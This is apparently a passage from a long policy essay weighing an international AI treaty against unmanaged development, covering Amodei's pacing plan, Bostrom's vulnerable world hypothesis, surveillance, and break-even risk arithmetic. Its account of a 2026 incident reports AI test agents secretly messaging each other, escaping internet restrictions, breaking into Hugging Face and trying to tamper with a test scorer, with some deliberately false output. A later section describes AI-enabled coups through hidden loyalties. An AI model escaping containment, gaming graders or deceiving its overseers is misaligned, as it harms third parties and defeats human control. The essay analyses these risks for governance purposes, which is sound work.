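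The article cites as a precedent a November 2024 agreement between Washington and Beijing that humans, not AI, should control decisions about nuclear weapons. Two years later the governments agreed on human control of military AI in general. This is a small example of one step leading to another, though the second agreement was broader than the first without being much deeper.

The best-known stepwise plan comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical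 levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
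3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei explaining that he starts with voluntary action because laws take time and AI is advancing quickly. Outside evaluators could build capacity much as the IAEA did. They would learn to recognise when an AI company had broken a promise, and that experience would help anyone who later wrote a law or a treaty.

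They could also give false assurance. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Unlike a bank, however, a company could send the evaluators away, because they are there by voluntary invitation. Bank supervisors were also in place before the 2008 financial crisis and did not prevent it.

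Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that by November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and that the White House accord encouraged similar steps elsewhere. He also outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. In this case, a voluntary measure has at least led the person who proposed it to ask for a compulsory one, though Congress may not agree.

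In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but thinks companies have already scaled back the first step. He says they have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also worries that a careless company could write a risk assessment that satisfied the law but revealed little. Inspectors often face such problems, and a law could fix some of them. But if the companies that volunteered object to full access, the unwilling ones will resist it more.

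The third step is by far the hardest. The New Indian Express describes four levels of possible agreement with China, rising from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Amodei takes the missile agreements of the 1970s as a model for one of the higher levels, a speed limit on self-improvement. The newspaper objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training its own successor looks from outside like one answering questions about recipes. Diplomats faced a similar verification problem in 1963 and left underground tests out of the treaty. An AI agreement that left out self-improvement would not cover what worries Amodei most.

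It is also uncertain where Amodei's steps would end. In November he called a pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz asks him to say whether he would want a pause that included everyone, and the answer matters to anyone deciding whether to support the early steps. Someone who wants the MIRI treaty could reasonably back embedded evaluators for the experience they would provide, but Amodei's steps may not lead to a halt.

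China would see the steps differently. Amodei wants the United States to keep restricting chip exports while it seeks an agreement, so that a slowdown does not let China overtake it. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins", which leaves even less room for concessions. China would have to open its laboratories to checks while the United States kept its main advantage, much as Baruch asked the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium while the United States kept its bombs. The comparison isn't exact, since China already has strong AI companies and Amodei would have American laboratories accept evaluators first. It would be fairer for each country to admit the other's inspectors to one laboratory on the same day, but both governments would have to risk some secrets before either had much reason to trust the other.

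## The case that unmanaged transformation is the greater risk

A strong AI treaty would be expensive and intrusive, and its drafters could easily get it wrong. Many of its supporters still think having no treaty would be worse. They argue that competition alone would then shape how AI develops, and nobody would be able to slow it down or change its course across borders.

### What "unmanaged" means

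In an unmanaged transformation, no institution can slow, check or redirect the technology in more than one country. Countries still have their own laws, companies still have their safety policies, and anyone can sign a voluntary accord.

If researchers proved tomorrow that a certain kind of training run was likely to end in disaster, the US government could probably stop such runs in the United States and the Chinese government could stop them in China, but neither could stop them in the other country. In that sense, AI in late 2026 is mostly unmanaged, despite a good deal of regulation.

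Some officials think existing law is enough. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, said in October that the AI Act can deal with the risk from rogue AI systems, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The Act covers American companies that sell in Europe, but it probably has less power over a model that a company never sells. Such a model caused the worst known incident of 2026.

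The United States openly defends the present arrangement. On 23 September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the UN Security Council for safeguards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that concerns about controlling AI justify neither a halt in developing it nor new global institutions to govern it, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). China's ambassador said that every country should choose its own AI technology, and he promoted open-source models, which are especially hard to manage across borders because anyone can download them.

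### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The most general version of the argument covers all technology. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided black balls through luck rather than care, and points out that nobody can uninvent a technology.

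Bostrom's main example starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could have asked other physicists to keep quiet, but to persuade them he would have had to explain the danger, which would have spread the idea. A government could have closed every physics department, but some of the students would have worked out why. In the optimistic version, once people began destroying cities, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries and raided homes to find them. In the pessimistic version, societies break up into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

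The hypothesis itself is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
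- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many pursue their own interests, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world moves far enough away from its current condition, which combines weak preventive policing, weak global governance and people with widely varying motives. Unmanaged transformation corresponds only to weak global governance, so a treaty could bring AI under management without giving the police any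 new powers over ordinary people.

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities into four types. The AI examples in the last column are not his.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy enough for a few malicious people | Easily made nuclear weapons | A model that helps small groups make a pathogen |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain by doing something devastating | A nuclear first strike with no fear of retaliation | States racing to build a system that may escape control |
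| 2b | Many actors each do a little damage | Much worse global warming | Organisations gradually handing their decisions to AI |
| 0 | A hidden risk that actors would have accepted even if they had cooperated | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | A system that everybody wrongly believes is safe |

An institution that suits one type of risk may be useless against another. Easily made weapons are dangerous because so many people could use them. If a million people could each destroy a city and one in 10,000 wanted to, about a hundred cities would be at risk. An agreement between governments to stop racing would do little about that, but would help most with Type 2a, where each government would prefer to hold back if the others did. Cooperation alone would not prevent the harm from a hidden risk, because the governments would go ahead together, unaware of the danger, though they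 might use a delay to look for the mistake.

The nuclear programme came close to two of these types. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations correctly indicated that it would not. Before a 1954 test, physicists calculated that a new bomb would yield 6 megatons. The bomb yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom thinks we may count ourselves lucky that the mistake was in the second calculation and not the first.

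He then imagines that the 1942 calculation had left a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that only ten more years of study could settle the question. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler wouldn't. Because of the rivalry, they might have gone ahead knowing the risk. Some AI developers describe their position similarly. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him.

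Bostrom calls his hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, the black ball may not be AI. The urn is also a crude model of invention, because one technology often supplies the defence against another, and a lot depends on which comes first. The word "sufficiently" makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since after any disaster its supporters could say that civilisation had not left the default condition far enough behind. The hypothesis is more useful for working out what sort of institution a danger would require than for showing that the danger exists.

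### The argument applied to AI

1. Competition rewards speed over care.
2. Some of the resulting harm could not be reversed.
3. Clear warning may come too late to build an institution.
4. Weak measures leave the competition in place.
5. So an unmanaged transformation is the greater risk.

The premises establish at most that the unmanaged risk is large. They do not fully support the conclusion, because they do not address how dangerous a strong institution would be. Until this year, even the case that the unmanaged risk is large was mostly theoretical.

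### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, with fewer safeguards than its public ones, could exploit software flaws. The agents, copies of these models acting on their own, were meant to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, describes how they found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained limited private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. An internal research model that the company never intended to release did most of this.

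| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident; it resumes testing within days |
| 11–12 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
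| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them with the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

OpenAI invited investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the investigators spent six days on the company's premises. According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and 700 joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

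The agents' motives were rather petty. They most often joined the attack to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick or tamper with it. They had misunderstood the scorer, and OpenAI says the effort did not improve their results. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The investigators found that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. More than 7% of the transcripts they studied contained deliberately false output, but the examples they saw were tests that were easy to notice.

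Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked outside investigators to review only 7 to 13 July, and that the agreed scope did not include the quality of its safeguards. The evidence of what the company knew in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI itself. Its admission is more believable because it is unflattering, but it may be incomplete.

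OpenAI's agents also got into a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, and by early September it had disclosed a fourth incident. On 20 September one of OpenAI's agents again got past restrictions on internet access during training.

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work. OpenAI quarantined the research model and delayed its largest training runs. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares models for release, and its biggest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. After the September incident, OpenAI said it would stop all other training in which its most capable models used tools, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company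 had shelved a model due for release in October.

### Speed and late warnings

In July, OpenAI restarted its tests within days of a security incident that it did not yet understand. This seems to fit the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams cut corners on safety because they want to win, but the published reports do not show that competition was the reason. OpenAI says that the people who handled the incident on 5 July did not know what a different team had seen in May, a kind of failure that also happens in organisations without rivals.

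The pauses are some evidence against the premise. Two companies held back valuable work while their competitors were free to continue, so competition evidently does not determine every decision. Customers may also reward care, since few want a supplier whose software breaks into other companies. But these pauses lasted weeks, and they began after the harm had become public. A company may find it much harder to stop for a danger that only its own staff can see.

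The incidents are better evidence of how slowly a developer can respond to warning signs. About eight weeks passed between the first sign that an OpenAI team noticed and the alert that uncovered the problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. If a developer can take that long to understand its own agents, a foreign government or an international body would probably take longer.

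Optimists can reply that this was the sort of warning they expected, loud and public but not very harmful. OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, it "might be the last one we get". That forecast seems too pessimistic, since more incidents followed within weeks, but more capable agents might leave fewer traces.

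Governments have been warned but have not yet built much in response. In September a UN scientific panel said that safeguards were "unravelling", according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set standards for containing AI models and keep a register of serious incidents. They also wanted developers to initially isolate frontier models from outside networks, under independent oversight, and said that voluntary commitments were not enough. As of mid-November no such body existed.

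Three months is a short time in diplomacy, so the delay proves little yet. It would matter more if the technology were moving as fast as some experts expect. The MIRI paper cites independent experts whose median dates for AI that can automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033.

The incidents show that a leading developer could lose control of its agents for days without realising it, which many people would have doubted a year earlier. They don't come close to showing that a catastrophe is likely. Stealing data from a technology company is very far from killing 1.2 billion people, and nobody is known to have died. The agents were pursuing a test score with their safeguards reduced, and OpenAI began to shut them down once it noticed them.

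### Irreversible harm and weak measures

The premise depends on *harm* that nobody could undo, because an irreversible change may not be bad. Nobody could abolish electricity, for example, and few people want to. Possible examples of irreversible harm include a dangerous model that thousands of people have downloaded and a government that used AI to make its own power permanent. The clearest example would be a superintelligence that resisted human control, because people would not be able to try again.

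That example is also the most disputed. The MIRI paper concedes that humanity could probably survive most of the other dangers it lists, including AI-assisted wars and engineered diseases, and its case for a halt rests mainly on loss of control. Someone who thinks AI will remain a tool could accept that it might do terrible damage and still expect people to recover and learn from the damage, as they did after 1945.

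Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely less on a single scenario and list five routes to a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something equally bad. Three are AI escaping human control, a seizure of power and a preventive war. The other two are slower. Repeated disruptions could weaken societies until they collapse, or people could gradually hand control to AI systems that each do what their users ask.

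These five routes rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives a reader little reason to reject the rest. If each had an independent 2% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 9.6%. The 2% is illustrative, and the chances would not really be independent, but a sceptic still has to answer five arguments instead of one. However, some of the five outcomes may be recoverable, and a treaty that limited training would help with some much more than others.

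Weak measures differ in how much of the competition they leave in place. The White House accord of September and an emergency line to Beijing do not change what a company or a government gains by finishing first, but national laws could to some extent. Aguirre wants every country to license AI developers, hold executives criminally liable for serious harm and shut unsafe companies out of its market. If the larger economies did all that, AI companies everywhere would have strong reasons to be careful, even without a treaty. These laws would have less effect on a military project, or on a government that considered its national champion too important to punish.

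The shared containment standard that the scientists propose might have prevented the July break-in, but it is a limited measure. It would not slow anybody down, and a developer could fully meet it while racing to build a system that no containment measures would hold.

### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, presents the best-developed opposing view. They think AI will be about as important as earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, and will spread at a similar pace. Companies have to build products around a new capability, reorganise work and satisfy regulators before it affects the economy. Those steps take years, which gives societies time to adapt.

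They also expect this slow adoption to filter out dangerous systems. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it anything important to do. They consider deception by AI an engineering problem that developers can work on with the help of AI.

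The July incident is awkward for the filter because the agents did their damage during a test, before anyone had adopted the model. Kapoor and Narayanan had already made a related concession in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They wrote that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology. The same is true of a runaway agent. However, OpenAI quarantined the model and tightened its controls, much as the paperclip example predicts, and most of its remedies were familiar from ordinary computer security.

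Narayanan and Kapoor oppose what they call nonproliferation, which limits how many people can obtain powerful AI through measures such as licences, export controls and bans on releasing models openly. They argue that the knowledge is already widespread and that training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become steadily harsher. They add that nonproliferation would leave everyone dependent on a few companies and their models, and that a single leak or breakthrough could defeat it. By their later estimate, publicly available models are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions would delay wider access by months at most.

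Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. Hospitals and power grids could use AI to find their own weaknesses before attackers do, and suppliers of synthetic DNA could screen orders better. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, makes resilience a core part of competing in AI, so the idea also appeals to people who want their country to win. But resilience requires patient, coordinated work from governments. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is bad at such work, and that the transition will not be smooth by default.

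Their strongest argument is that, because experts will probably go on disagreeing, policies should help, or at least do no harm, whichever side turns out to be right. Early-warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more international cooperation all pass this test. A long halt fails it, because if AI is a normal technology, the halt would give up large benefits for little gain. Encouraging open models also fails, as they acknowledge, because it might make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend pursuing such measures cautiously for now, while governments become better prepared to change course.

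That readiness is harder to achieve than it sounds. Nobody can recall an open model after its release. If governments discovered in 2029 that they had to limit training, they would need to know where the chips were and have some way to check on each other. Most of the preparation would have to happen earlier, and it would look much like the groundwork for a treaty. People who think AI is a normal technology could support that groundwork without wanting the treaty, as a modest precaution in case they are wrong.

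Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on harms that have not happened, restricts people who are not responsible for them, or bypasses the normal process of government. A treaty to stop superintelligence would clearly do the first and probably the second, but it would not have to do the third. Ratification by the US Senate after a public debate would be a more normal process than an executive order or a private promise by six companies.

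### How far experts disagree

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts wrote with Bengio as chair, gives no single probability of disaster. It records that some experts consider a loss of human control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention given how severe it would be. According to the report, almost any pace of progress is plausible until 2030, from a plateau to a dramatic acceleration. The report appeared in February, before the summer's incidents.

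Those who do give numbers differ greatly. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI specialists and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. A larger survey of AI researchers followed in 2023. The MIRI paper cites the estimates from Bengio and Amodei below.

| Source | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
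| Median AI specialist, 2022 | The same | 3% |
| Median AI researcher, 2023 | An extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | 5% |
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | 20% |
| Dario Amodei | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | 10–25% |

The estimates differ partly because the rows describe different events. The median also doesn't show that 38% of respondents in the 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. At the high end of the range, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats extinction as the expected result.

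Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are no basis for policy. An insurer can count past car accidents and a poker player can calculate the odds, but there is no comparable record or model for an AI catastrophe. They are right that these estimates are personal judgements, and quoting them to the nearest percentage point is unjustified, but that doesn't mean the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is zero and that research might tell us. They compare it to an asteroid that in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the uncertainty.

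Astronomers could measure that asteroid without bringing it closer, but some of the research needed to settle the question about superintelligence may require building systems that are nearly superintelligent. Researchers can answer part of the question using less capable models, and differing views on how large that part is probably explain much of the disagreement about whether to slow down.

### The cost of waiting

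Delay would also do harm. If advanced AI would prevent a million deaths a year from disease, then a five-year halt would let five million people die. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, accept that getting such benefits earlier is better, all else being equal. They also describe an argument that delay would not improve safety much, because safety researchers learn most from the most capable models and may soon rely on them as assistants.

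These costs are real, but they are smaller if AI spreads slowly. If companies and hospitals need years to make use of each advance, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, they would still be learning to use today's models for most of a five-year halt. People who expect AI to transform medicine almost at once have much more reason to worry about delay. Safety researchers would also have plenty to study during a halt, because the models that broke into Hugging Face already behave in ways that nobody fully understands.

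Without a treaty, progress in 2026 was interrupted by sudden stops, not steady as opponents of a treaty sometimes imply. OpenAI decided by itself when to pause, which work to include and when the danger had passed. Customers could not plan for these decisions, and rivals had no duty to stop too. OpenAI paused only after the damage had occurred, and a company in a weaker financial position might not have paused at all.

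Company pauses are faster than a treaty, since they can begin the same afternoon a problem is found and end as soon as engineers fix it. An international rule would be slower and could also be arbitrary, since MIRI's drafters admit that most of their numbers are guesses. But every developer would know the limit before starting a training run and know that its competitors faced the same one.

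## The dangers of powerful institutions, and how to compare the risks

An institution able to stop the United States or China from building superintelligence would have more power over them than any international body has ever had. Its leaders could abuse that power, or the institution could fail while everyone relied on it. Climate scientists use the term "response risk" for harm caused by trying to prevent a danger. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) complain that the most influential work on human extinction tends to ignore response risk.

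### Power in a few hands

A joint AGI project would concentrate power more than a treaty or a certification scheme, because it would own the technology as well as make the rules. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with several competing ones. Competitors have the skill and the motive to expose each other's misconduct, and they have to sell good models to keep customers. A single project could keep its best model to itself. It would probably also work more closely with the government, since there is only one president to deal with, and the two would then be weaker checks on each other.

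The worst result would be a seizure of power. A coup normally needs the help of many soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how advanced AI could remove that obstacle. Leaders could have an AI workforce that obeyed only them, someone could build a hidden loyalty into a widely used system, or a few people could have sole access to AI that surpassed human experts in strategy, weapons development and cyberattack. Heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects would run a joint project, and Forethought names these same groups as the most likely plotters.

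Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI for secret loyalties, sharing frontier systems among several stakeholders, and having governments buy critical AI from several independent suppliers. A single project would rule out the last safeguard. It could let many companies adapt and sell its models, and its charter could forbid it to lobby or buy newspapers. But Forethought points out that such limits would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", so a powerful project could drop them more easily. The 2024 analysis concludes, with great uncertainty, that merging the Western projects would probably do more harm than good.

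In January 2026, just over a year later, Forethought tentatively favoured an international project. The two views are compatible, because one government's project would be easier to capture than one shared among nine. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if AI improved so quickly that the first project to build AGI became, in effect, a world government. If several democracies shared control and one turned authoritarian, the others could resist. In Forethought's design, nobody could decrypt the model unless two-thirds of the nine founders agreed. This would be a real obstacle to theft by one member, but less of one to misuse, because somebody has to decrypt a model before anyone can run it.

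A halt would create a smaller danger of this kind, since nobody would have a superintelligence to seize. That supports the MIRI drafters' view that their treaty would threaten freedom less than the present course does. The view is less convincing for ordinary abuses of power, because the treaty would give every member a legal reason to watch its scientists. *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay against centralised power, concedes that scattered development may make high safety standards harder to maintain.

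### Surveillance and Bostrom's remedies

The hardest case comes from Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. If some future invention would let almost anyone destroy a city, he sees two general remedies: preventive policing good enough to stop any individual or small group, and global governance good enough to stop any state.

He illustrates such policing with a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would wear around the neck. Software looks for suspicious behaviour and alerts an officer, who can speak to the wearer or send a drone or the police. At $140 per person each year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output. Milder surveillance would not be enough, because a single missed plotter could destroy a city. Governments might also have only days between learning of such an invention and its first use, so they would have to build the system beforehand.

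Bostrom accepts that a system on standby would make oppression more likely even if its builders meant well. As a safeguard, he suggests splitting authority so that the system works only with permission from several independent parties, and each official sees only what the task requires. He thinks this may be technically possible but leaves open how likely it is in practice. He also says he offers no overall judgement on whether the world should adopt either remedy. Cremer and Kemp are therefore a little unfair to call surveillance and policing his "preferred solution".

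Their other objections are stronger. They point out that the organisations that would run the surveillance, such as militaries, large technology companies and powerful states, often create the danger themselves. A government racing to build superintelligence could tag every citizen and leave its own laboratory unmonitored. They also say there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. This counts for less here because the programmes they have in mind were far less intrusive than Bostrom's tags.

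*On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such measures may be unnecessary because few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That is true, but one in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide.

AI does not yet require anything like this. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, so inspectors can watch data centres instead of people. This limited mandate is the main safeguard against intrusive surveillance that supporters of a strong AI treaty can offer, but better training methods would gradually weaken it. If the computation needed for a given model keeps falling threefold each year, work that takes sixteen chips today will take one chip in about two and a half years. Inspectors would then have to look for single chips, which could be in anybody's house. The MIRI draft's limits on research, unpleasant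 as they are, would help to delay that point by letting officials monitor a few thousand researchers so that they don't have to monitor everyone.

Cremer and Kemp would rather stop a dangerous technology than build it and then police the public. They ask why so many people who fear extinction dismiss bans as impossible, and cite the 1976 convention against hostile weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research in that field. But weather weapons were of little use to armies, so governments gave up much less than they would by abandoning superintelligence. A ban on something governments badly want would need inspectors and penalties, which could create some of the dangers that Cremer and Kemp describe.

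### Rules that outlast their reason

Cremer and Kemp call governments' tendency to answer a threat with emergency powers that reassert their authority the "Stomp Reflex". The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and many of its powers outlived the emergency. Nuclear weapons left the president with sole authority to order a launch. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study which found that more people died in natural disasters when governments used more emergency provisions, even after accounting for the disaster's severity. Badly run governments may both rely on emergency powers and manage disasters poorly, so the powers may not have caused the deaths.

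A temporary rule can last because it creates jobs and budgets, and because no official wants the blame if disaster follows its repeal. A halt on AI could also last because limits on research may prevent scientists from gathering the evidence that would justify lifting it. The MIRI drafters would keep the halt until developers can build superintelligence safely, which they say could take decades. They also cite a 2025 public statement calling for broad scientific consensus and strong public support before anyone goes ahead. These conditions are sensible, but a few stubborn experts could dispute for a long time whether a consensus existed.

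The usual safeguard is an expiry date. Forethought's joint project would begin under an interim treaty, and members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. This would give them a chance to correct mistakes, provided no member had become too powerful to bargain with by then.

Expiry dates often fail to end the powers they apply to. Congress set one for sixteen of the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions, then made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. Expiry dates can also help anyone willing to cheat by stockpiling chips and waiting for the treaty to lapse. It might be better to give the parts of a treaty different durations. The limits on research could expire every few years unless members renewed them, while the register of chips stayed in force, because it does less harm and takes longer to rebuild.

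### False assurance

Inspectors who find nothing may reassure governments too much. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a country has a secret project, and inspectors would find such a project 60% of the time. A clean report lowers the chance to about 9%:

(0.20 × 0.40) ÷ (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80) = 0.09

A government that treated the report as a guarantee might cut back its own intelligence work and end up less safe than it was without inspectors. Certificates for AI models carry a similar danger, because a hospital or an army may give a certified system more responsibility than the tests justify.

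*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests separating the people who measure the risk from those who manage it. A dedicated team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development. People would at least be less likely to mistake a published estimate of 9% for a guarantee than they would a certificate. The paper also calls for plans to respond to a power grab inside the project, but the people writing those plans might work for the person who attempts it.

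### War over enforcement

If a treaty permits force, somebody has to decide when to use it, and may have to rely on poor intelligence. Some American officials were willing to use force against nuclear rivals even without a treaty. In January 1946 General Groves wrote that a ruthlessly realistic America would destroy the capacity to make atomic weapons in any country it did not fully trust. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, the navy secretary Francis Matthews spoke of starting a war "to compel cooperation for peace". The Truman administration disowned his speech, and days later the air force suspended the head of its war college for similar remarks. A major strategy review had already rejected preventive war that spring.

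Baruch wanted the treaty itself to include swift punishment for violations. That could have made war more likely, because any suspected violation would have become a test of whether the treaty meant anything. But the officials who talked of preventive war were afraid of a rival's weapon, and governments can have that fear in an unmanaged race too. A treaty gives governments a legal justification for force, but also better information and milder penalties to try first. Whether it makes war more likely overall probably depends on how good the inspections are.

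A joint project could provoke war with the countries it excludes. Forethought thinks that if the project looked like a future world government, these countries might steal its models, neglect safety to catch up, or attack its data centres. The proposed remedy is to give them large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. The benefits could begin at once, but the promises are harder to believe because excluded countries would need them most when the project had become too powerful for anyone to enforce them.

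### The break-even comparison

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% without a strong institution. The institution has a 30% chance of working, and if it works it halves the risk. It then removes

0.10 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.015,

or 1.5 percentage points. If the harms on both sides are equally bad, it is worth having only if it adds less than 1.5 points of risk through tyranny, war and the other dangers. With an unmanaged risk of 1%, the allowance is only 0.15 points. These inputs are invented, but real estimates of the unmanaged risk differ by more than a factor of ten, and the allowance differs by the same factor.

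The next table assumes that the institution adds 1 point of risk, except in the last row.

| Input changed | Points removed | Worth having? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | Yes |
| Unmanaged risk is 5% | 0.75 | No |
| Unmanaged risk is 1% | 0.15 | No |
| Chance of working is 60% | 3 | Yes |
| Chance of working is 10% | 0.5 | No |
| A working institution cuts the risk by a fifth | 0.6 | No |
| The institution adds 2 points | 1.5 | No |

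If the institution adds 1 point of risk, it is no longer worth having if the unmanaged risk falls below 6.7%, the chance that it works falls below 20%, or the reduction in risk falls below a third. Whether the unmanaged risk is 5% or 10% therefore affects the decision, but whether it is 15% or 25% does not, because the institution is worth having at either figure.

The total risk also depends on how long the institution lasts. An institution that added a tenth of a point of risk each year would use up the allowance of 1.5 points in about fifteen years. If most of the danger from AI came during a short transition, this would be a strong reason to end the institution soon afterwards. A halt that may last for decades is harder to justify, because the added risk could exceed the allowance.

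Treating the added risk as a single number hides the difference between dangers that arise only if the institution works and those that arise mainly if it fails. An institution that nobody obeys can't tyrannise anyone, but it can give false assurance. Zaidi and Dafoe drew a related lesson from the nuclear talks, that attempts at cooperation carry strategic, diplomatic, political and technological risks.

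Suppose, then, that a working institution adds 2 points of risk and a failed one adds 1. Success removes 5 points (half of 10%), so the institution's net benefit is

0.30 × (5 − 2) − 0.70 × 1 = 0.2 points.

The institution is only just worth having, and would not be if its chance of working were below 25%. If failure did no harm, that chance would not affect whether to support it. Someone who put the chance at 10% would expect the institution to remove 0.3 points, and someone who put it at 60% would expect it to remove 1.8 points, so both would support it despite disagreeing about its feasibility.

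People can also agree on feasibility and reach opposite conclusions. Suppose two people give the institution a 30% chance of working, but one thinks a working institution would add 2 points of risk and the other thinks it would add 6. The second should oppose it even if success were certain, and may be relieved that success is unlikely. Arguing that a treaty is more achievable than it seems would only strengthen that person's opposition.

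### What the sum leaves out

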